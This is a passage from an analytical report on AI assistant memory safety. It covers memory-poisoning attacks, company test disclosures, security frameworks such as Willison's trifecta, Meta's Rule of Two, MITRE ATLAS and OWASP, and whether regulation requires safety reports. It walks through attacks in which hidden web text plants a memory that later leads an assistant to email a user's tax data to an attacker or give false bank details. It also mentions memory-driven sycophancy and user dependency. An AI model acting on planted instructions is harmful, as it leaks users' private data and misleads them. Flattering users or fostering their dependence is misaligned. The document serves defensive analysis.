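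TechRepublic lists emails, webpages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as ways for malicious instructions to reach the model, but not stored memories. A planted memory would appear in a later session among notes about the user, which a model has more reason to trust than a stranger's web page. In the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude rarely stored planted instructions but often acted on those already in its context.

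*MemoryDojo* tested one of the same models, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI reports a 2.94% success rate for indirect attacks on it, but in the benchmark even the basic attack wording worked in more than a fifth of the sessions where it first appeared.

Both numbers could be correct, since the attacks and tools were different and the researchers may have used a different version of the model. OpenAI's percentage is also an average over attempts in its own test environments, and TechRepublic points out that this isn't the probability of a breach in real use. But someone who saw only the 2.94% would probably have underestimated the risk for an agent with memory.

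### What Anthropic tested in October 2025

In its first launch post, in September 2025, Anthropic wrote in general terms that memory introduced new safety considerations. It said it would therefore start with workplace plans and continue testing how memory worked in different uses before offering it more widely.

Six weeks later Anthropic extended memory to individual subscribers and said it had done such testing. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reports that Anthropic tested whether memory would reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude go along with the user too readily (over-accommodation), or lead to attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards.

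Over-accommodation resembles the sycophancy that Jain and colleagues later found, and harmful patterns could include the build-up of bleak themes that Guo and colleagues later simulated. "Bypass" is harder to interpret. It could refer to a harmless history that makes a dangerous request look innocent, or to a user who stores an instruction in one chat to weaken Claude's refusals in the next. Neither involves an outsider planting a memory, so this item doesn't count in the table as a test for indirect prompt injection.

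The tests seem to have found problems. Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had identified areas where Claude's responses needed refinement and had made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions". Memory had changed Claude's behaviour enough for Anthropic to alter the feature before releasing it more widely.

The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces memory feature for Claude Pro and Max* also covers the testing, but none of the three reports includes a figure, an example of a bad response or a description of the adjustments. So an outsider can't tell whether memory had made Claude slightly too agreeable in a few odd cases or seriously worse, or how much of the problem remained after the adjustments. Team and Enterprise customers had already been using memory for six weeks by then, and the reports don't mention whether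 the adjustments fixed a problem those customers had been experiencing.

### Claude's instructions about attachment

The instructions that *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* discusses give some idea of what worried Anthropic. Mowshowitz credits another person for the text, so it appears to have come from a user rather than an announcement. Much of it covers conversational manners: Claude should use a memory only when it is relevant, as though it simply knew the fact, and should match the user's technical level and preferred style.

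Another part told Claude to be especially careful not to let users become emotionally attached to it or dependent on it. It said Claude should keep a professional emotional distance and watch for "dependency indicators", which included a user saying that talking to Claude helps.

Mowshowitz assumes that Anthropic feared a repeat of what happened with GPT-4o, a flattering model with memory that some users became attached to in unhealthy ways. He thinks the fear was misplaced, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least sycophantic models and its chats had a length limit. He also thinks that the instructions would make many harmless conversations colder, and that "talking to you helps" is an ordinary thing to say. He would rather have a separate program look for troubling chats and leave the rest alone.

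However, one reader commented that a professional therapist ought to keep a similar distance, though the reader doubted that a language model could do it properly. Mowshowitz also concedes that people inside Anthropic may know things he doesn't.

Test results would have helped readers judge the instructions. A blunt instruction would look like a reasonable precaution if Claude with memory had encouraged dependence in, say, one test conversation in 20, but the drawbacks for everyone else would be hard to justify if Claude had hardly ever done so. The instructions may have been one of Anthropic's targeted adjustments, but nothing in the reports connects the two.

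### Bias, and OpenAI's tests of wellbeing

The closest thing to a wellbeing test in OpenAI's memory posts is a 2024 line about taking steps to assess and mitigate biases. The post doesn't specify which biases. An obvious candidate is a stored detail, such as the user's sex or religion, changing answers to questions where it should make no difference.

A fairness test that OpenAI ran on ChatGPT agent could be adapted to measure whether memory makes the assistant biased. In the original test, the user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, then asks for something creative, such as a fairy tale, in the same conversation. Graders look for differences in the answers that reflect harmful gender stereotypes. The adapted test would store the name in a saved memory and make the request a week later.

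The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test that uses information from other conversations. OpenAI gave the model difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which no single message reveals what the user intends. It then repeated the test with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI reports significant gains on all the test sets. Safety context is presumably the system behind the safety summaries that OpenAI described in May 2026.

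But that system is separate from the personal memory that ChatGPT uses to tailor its answers, so the test can't show whether remembering months of a user's sadness makes those answers worse. According to the card, the model also improved on emotional reliance in tests designed for users under 18. Those tests are closer to what the Raine family alleges in its lawsuit, but OpenAI's description of them doesn't mention memory.

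Common Sense Media (2026), an outside group, assessed Claude in March 2026 with memory on and off, using test accounts that represented 13- to 17-year-olds. It concluded that Claude had strong safety features within a conversation. When testers suggested that they were in crisis, Claude offered a helpline and stayed on the subject even when they tried to change it. The group didn't separate chats with memory from those without in this finding, which concerns danger that shows up in a single conversation. Comparing the two settings over several weeks of chats would be more useful, and any outside tester with a few accounts could do this.

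### Google's list of failures

Google published no figures for Personal Intelligence, but it was the most open of the three about what goes wrong. Woodward wrote that Google had tested the system extensively but had not eliminated its mistakes. Venkatachary described those mistakes over several pages, with examples.

Several of the disclosed problems involve applying a true fact too broadly, which Venkatachary calls tunnel vision. Someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy and is told only about running socks. This resembles the cross-domain leakage that *PersistBench* measured.

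Other mistakes come from relying on documents that the user didn't write to inform an assistant. Gemini might recommend the sequel to a book because a confirmation email shows that the user bought it, even though they returned it the next day. It might also suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has divorced. These errors are mostly embarrassing, but the divorce example could hurt, and a user might reasonably want to know whether it happens once in a hundred such requests or once in a million.

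The paper also acknowledges that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections. For example, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini recommends a steakhouse again. Google encourages people to tell Gemini when something is wrong, but Gemini could presumably also overlook a correction to a false memory planted by a malicious email.

Google's list includes misjudging what the user wants, but not sycophancy, in which the system agrees with the user's mistakes because it has learned what they believe. The list also omits false information that someone deliberately put in the inbox. The emails in Google's examples are all genuine, and Gemini misreads them.

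### The figures OpenAI published

OpenAI measured three abilities in the June 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory. The first was recall, such as remembering which camera someone owns when they ask about accessories for it. The second was following preferences, and the third was keeping up with the passage of time, so that ChatGPT doesn't treat last month's trip as still going on. OpenAI compared the new system with its 2024 and 2025 systems for Plus and Pro users.

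Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results for the two later systems:

| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements. Failures of recall almost halved, from 32.1% to 17.2%, and so did failures to keep up with time. But the new system still failed to follow a preference in more than a quarter of the tests. At that rate, about two of the seven dinners planned for the vegetarian in the earlier example would contain meat. The failure rate in ordinary use may be lower, because companies often choose test questions that are difficult for their systems, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its post how it chose these.

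All three tests measure whether ChatGPT makes good use of true information. As OpenAI describes them, none includes a memory that shouldn't be there. A planted memory passes through the same steps as a real one, so a system that is better at storing and recalling the vegetarian's diet may also be better at doing the same with the brand of stock cube that a recipe planted.

In the earlier worked example, a poisoned document affected an average of 1.8 later sessions. Recall rose by a factor of about 1.2 (82.8 divided by 67.9). If recall of planted entries rose as much as recall of real ones, the average would rise to about 2.2 sessions. It might not rise at all, since a background process that reads many chats could discard a claim that appears in only one. OpenAI could find out by adding false entries to the tests it already runs.

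A second limitation of the recall test is that OpenAI's post describes no penalty for using a memory where it doesn't belong. The post says the model scores well when it correctly uses the relevant context, so a system could raise its score by bringing more memories into every answer. *PersistBench* avoids this problem by testing for leakage as well as useful recall. OpenAI's preference test may cover part of the problem, because one of its examples is a user who asks ChatGPT not to bring up someone called Stan again.

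OpenAI and Google also disagree a little about what counts as success. OpenAI's post illustrates the benefit of memory with two plans for a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual sights and plenty of food stalls. With memory, it plans the trip around wildlife and photography, and advises against relying on the food stalls because the user dislikes cramped seating. OpenAI presents the second plan as better, and for this user it probably is. But it is fairly similar to Google's coffee-shop tour of Australia, which Google counts as a failure.

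## Should memory count as a change in risk that needs its own safety document?

Memory changes an assistant's risks enough to justify a published safety statement, though a page or two would probably do. No existing rule clearly requires one. The main reason to publish one is that memory can make two fairly safe sessions dangerous in combination, but a safety check may assess each session separately.

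### Where memory fits in the lethal trifecta

In a post of 16 June 2025, Willison warned against combining private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel in one assistant. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the assistant send the private data out through the channel. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

According to Willison, companies have usually fixed such flaws by closing the outbound channel. He distrusts products that promise to detect the attacks, because catching 95% of them would be inadequate in web security. He advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination.

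The post doesn't discuss memory, but memory can supply two of the three items on its list. A user's stored details are private data, and a planted memory is untrusted content that no longer appears to come from an outside source.

Willison's test applies to the whole assistant, so an assistant that can ever do all three things fails it, with or without memory. Many useful assistants would fail. Checking each session separately is less restrictive, but it works only if nothing harmful passes from one session to the next.

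### Monday and Thursday

Suppose a woman sets up a new assistant and, on Monday, asks it to summarise a web page that compares accounting programs. Its memory is empty, and it can't access her files or send anything out. Hidden text on the page makes it save a note that she wants every tax summary copied to an email address, supposedly her accountant's.

By Thursday she has connected her files and email. She asks the assistant to write a tax summary from her own records and email it to her husband, a task that doesn't require opening anything a stranger wrote. But the system retrieves the note because it is about tax summaries, and the assistant also sends a copy to the attacker.

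| Condition | Monday | Thursday | Both days together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Untrusted content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outbound channel | No | Yes | Yes |

A check on each session would pass both. Rehberger's SpAIware attack on ChatGPT used the same gap.

A developer could close the gap by tracking where memories come from. Give each session s a label T(s):

T(s) = 1 if session s reads untrusted content, or if the system loads a memory written in an earlier session with T = 1

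T(s) = 0 otherwise

Monday's session gets a 1 because of the web page, and so does Thursday's because it loads Monday's note. The check now finds all three conditions on Thursday and can prompt the user before the email is sent.

The drawback is that the label spreads. Suppose one session in five reads outside material, every session saves something, and the system loads all memories every time. After ten sessions, the chance that at least one memory carries the label is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Once one does, every later session carries it too, so the user would soon be approving almost everything. Leaving labelled memories out of any session that has both private data and an outbound channel would be less disruptive, but the assistant would then sometimes ignore true things it had learned about the user.

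### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which draws on Willison's trifecta, is a rule for individual sessions. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

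"Change state" means altering something, such as a file or a booking, so saving a memory seems to count as C. Monday's session would then have A and C, and Thursday's would have B and C, so both would satisfy the rule. Meta considers A and C safe together because an injection can do little without sensitive data or systems. That is true on Monday, but the note is still there on Thursday, when the assistant does have access to sensitive data or systems.

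A stricter reading of the rule could cover this case. An agent that needs all three properties must either start a new session, which Meta describes as having a fresh context window, or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. A session that begins with notes from earlier ones arguably doesn't have a fresh context. A developer could also count Monday's note as an untrustworthy input on Thursday. The coding agent in Meta's examples already filters the sources in its context by who wrote them, and the same filter could cover memories if the system recorded where they came from. But Meta doesn't mention memory, so developers would have to work this out.

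The stricter reading would also be hard to satisfy. After a few months, the assistant's memory of the woman would contain plenty of private data. Any session that loaded that memory, read a web page and could save a new memory would then have all three properties, even without access to email. Meta concedes that asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective for some background processes, and ChatGPT's dreaming is a background process.

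### The MITRE and OWASP entries

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways attackers target AI systems. In September 2025, MITRE created an entry for AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), a technique in which an attacker manipulates the text in an agent's context to change its behaviour persistently. The entry has two subdivisions: Memory, where the change lasts into future chat sessions, and Thread, where it lasts for the rest of one chat.

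ATLAS lists memory poisoning as an attack technique, which gives security teams a common name for it but no way to decide whether an assistant's memory is safe enough to launch. In February 2026, Microsoft used the technique's ATLAS number, AML.T0080, to classify promotional prompts it had found in "Summarize with AI" links. Three months later, MITRE's revised entry still rated the technique "Demonstrated" rather than "Realized", the label for techniques that real attackers have used. The lower rating is defensible because Microsoft counted attempts, not successes.

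OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, gives memory its own category, ASI06 (Memory & Context Poisoning), in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of that list, recommends isolating and encrypting memory, checking outside content before an agent stores it, and logging where content came from.

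OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, argues that memory deserves the same scrutiny as credentials. Its main example is Cisco's attack on Claude Code. The writer was part of the Cisco team, so the post doesn't independently support Cisco's view. The writer thinks Anthropic's change was the right fix for that attack, but asks how many other tools still trust whatever is in memory.

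OWASP also has a list for language model applications in general. According to Invicti (2026), a security company, the August 2026 edition widened its prompt injection category to include memory persistence. OWASP therefore treats memory as part of prompt injection in this list and as a separate risk in the other.

| Approach | How it treats memory | What it would find on Monday and Thursday |
|---|---|---|
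| Willison's trifecta | Not mentioned, but memory can hold private data and untrusted content | A problem with the assistant as a whole, but not with either session |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Not mentioned, but saving a memory fits "change state" | No problem, unless the note counts as an untrustworthy input |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique | An example of AML.T0080 |
| OWASP's list for agents | A separate category of risk | An example of ASI06, and a failure to check content before storing it |

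None of the four requires a company to publish anything.

### What triggers a safety report?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework among them. These frameworks set out the tests and protections a company intends to use as its models become more capable.

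Memory gives the model information about the user without making it better at, for example, biology or hacking, so a trigger based on capability alone would miss it. Companies can still voluntarily publish a safety report on a product, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent. But none of the eleven memory launches compared in the previous section came with published results from safety tests.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to covering memory. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the planned start of enforcement. The Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. For each of these models, the company gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining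 why it considers the risks acceptable.

The company must update this report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The European Commission's Code gives examples such as giving the model additional tools and materially changing how AI systems use the model. Memory could fit both examples, because assistants often write memories with a tool, and connecting memory to Gmail changes what the model works with. When the change is deliberate, the company has to finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

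But a company could also argue that memory doesn't qualify. The safety chapter is about models rather than AI systems, and much of what makes memory work is outside the model. Companies are still supposed to consider the surrounding software, though, as far as they can foresee it. The change must also affect a systemic risk, and a planted preference for a stock cube doesn't fall under any of the four the Code names: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

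Harmful manipulation is the closest match, since it includes personalised persuasion of large populations, particularly when people can't reasonably detect it. The Code also tells companies to consider risks to public mental health, which might include the risk that memory makes an assistant too agreeable.

Even if memory did trigger an update, users might never see it. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the company must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of how a model fits into larger systems and how their parts interact, so it could learn much of what Pulipaka and colleagues had to reconstruct from leaked prompts.

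California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a narrower trigger. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, the developer must publish the report before deployment.

Adding memory can leave the model itself unchanged, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. A company would find that harder to argue if it also retrained the model to use memory better.

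SB 53 also targets catastrophic risks, such as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in property damage. In *MemoryDojo*, one of the attacker's aims was a $10 transfer. Even if stolen money counted as property damage, an attacker would need more than 100 million such transfers to pass that threshold. An earlier draft would have let California's attorney general revise some of the law's definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version instead has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. Extending the law to features like memory would therefore probably take another vote by the legislature.

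### The case for a separate document

A simple prompt injection test shows an assistant a malicious page and checks whether it misbehaves. The assistant in Monday's session could pass that test, because it gives the woman her summary and sends nothing out. Pulipaka and colleagues call this attack "sleeper" memory poisoning because it can stay dormant until a later conversation, and *MemoryDojo* found effects more than thirty sessions after the injection. A company could therefore accurately report a very low figure for prompt injection and still have a serious memory problem.

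Companies can change memory without releasing a new model, and Anthropic changed Claude's twice in the summer of 2026. A system card written before those changes would describe a different memory. Running longer tests and putting the results in the model's ordinary system card would therefore be enough only if the company never changed memory between model releases.

Memory also separates the harm from its cause. Someone investigating Thursday's email would find an ordinary request, the woman's own files and a note about her accountant in that session, but not the web page. The European Commission's Code warns that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the information that explains it may be scattered or overwritten, so the company needs to keep records beforehand. That information is more likely to be lost when a memory rewrites its own entries.

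The same problem makes incident counts hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's experts still rank prompt injection first, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it.

A log showing where each memory came from would be more useful to an investigator than a published document, but outsiders can't know whether a company keeps such a log unless it tells them.

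Sotiropoulos argues more broadly that risks that used to arise in a controlled training process can now arise while people are using the product, because companies increasingly adapt agents by giving them memories instead of fine-tuning them (training an existing model further). Under the EU's Code, further training can be a reason to update a Model Report, so it would be odd to ignore memory when companies use it for a similar purpose.

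Saving a memory is only partly like fine-tuning a model. Fine-tuning changes the model for everyone who uses that version and is hard to reverse, while a memory normally affects one account, whose owner can delete it. Text on a popular web page could reach many accounts, but it would affect only those where the assistant saved it as a memory and later retrieved and used it.

### The case against

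If an assistant can't send data out or take actions, a planted memory mostly makes its answers wrong. Assistants also give wrong answers for many other reasons, which don't each get their own safety document. Meta's rule isn't designed to prevent misinformation, which Meta counts among the less serious results of prompt injection.

But a wrong answer can cost the user money if they act on it. MITRE describes an exercise from August 2024 in which the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot by email. When a user looked up a supplier's bank details before making a transfer, Copilot gave the attacker's account details instead and cited the email as its source. The attack didn't need an outbound channel because the user would make the payment. Zenity put the false details in a searchable email rather than a memory, but a planted memory could have the same effect even after the user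 had deleted the email. The objection is more convincing for the promotional entries that Microsoft found, many of which would at worst bias a recommendation.

Existing tests already measure whether a model resists injected instructions, and a model that resists them will rarely store them in memory. This is another reason to doubt that memory needs its own safety document. But these tests may miss false statements that contain no instructions, memories written by background programs, and entries already stored.

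*MemoryDojo* ran one model with five memory systems and found that results also depend on the memory system. A test of the model alone therefore can't show how vulnerable a given product is.

The work of writing a separate document for memory is an objection that is harder to dismiss. Assistants have many features that carry something into later sessions, including custom instructions, file libraries and projects. If memory needs a document, all of these might seem to need one too. The people who write these documents are often the people who would otherwise be fixing problems, and hardly anyone would read many nearly identical documents.

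A narrow trigger would keep the number down. A company could publish or update a statement only when:

- memory starts drawing on a new source,
- a different program starts writing it, or
- sessions that use it gain new ways to act or send data out.

A new settings page or a launch in another country wouldn't count. Neither would custom instructions, because users type those themselves. By this rule, about seven of the eleven launches in the previous section would have needed a statement: each company's earliest listed launch, OpenAI's changes of April 2025 and June 2026, Claude's shared memory for chat and Cowork, and Google's Personal Intelligence. Seven short documents from three large companies in two and a half years doesn't seem excessive. The companies could also reuse earlier test results that still applied, as the EU's Code allows for its own assessments.

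### What a short statement could contain

The table shows what a statement might cover, with example answers for an imaginary assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Sources | The assistant can save memories from messages, uploaded files and web pages, but not from email. |
| Writing | The model writes memories during the chat, and a notice shows the exact text. |
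| Use | Memories can appear in any chat outside a project, including chats where the assistant can send email. |
| Planted instructions | Of 1,000 poisoned documents, 20 led to a stored memory. Of those 20 memories, 12 affected at least one of the next ten sessions. |
| Planted facts | Of 1,000 documents with a false claim but no instruction, 90 led to a stored memory. Of those 90 memories, 40 affected at least one of the next ten sessions. |
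| Agreeing with the user | The assistant wrongly agreed with the user in 10% of test questions with memory off and 14% with memory on. |
| Removal | Each memory links to its source. Deleting it also deletes any copies made from it. |
| After an attack | When the company blocks an attack, it also searches for memories the attack has already planted. |
| Version | The results apply to the memory system released on a given date. |

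The two kinds of planted memory need separate rows, because a model can be good at ignoring planted instructions and still treat false claims as true. In this example, planted instructions succeed from start to finish 1.2% of the time and planted facts 4%. A company that published only the first figure would understate the risk from false claims by more than a factor of three.

The statement should also describe how hard the tests were, including whether the attackers knew about the defences and whether the later sessions covered the same subject as the planted memory. It could leave out the wording of the attacks, as OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent did.

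Most users, probably including the woman who asked about accounting software, wouldn't read even a page of this. But her employer's security team might, and they could see from the first three rows alone that a web page can write a memory and that a later chat with access to email can use it.
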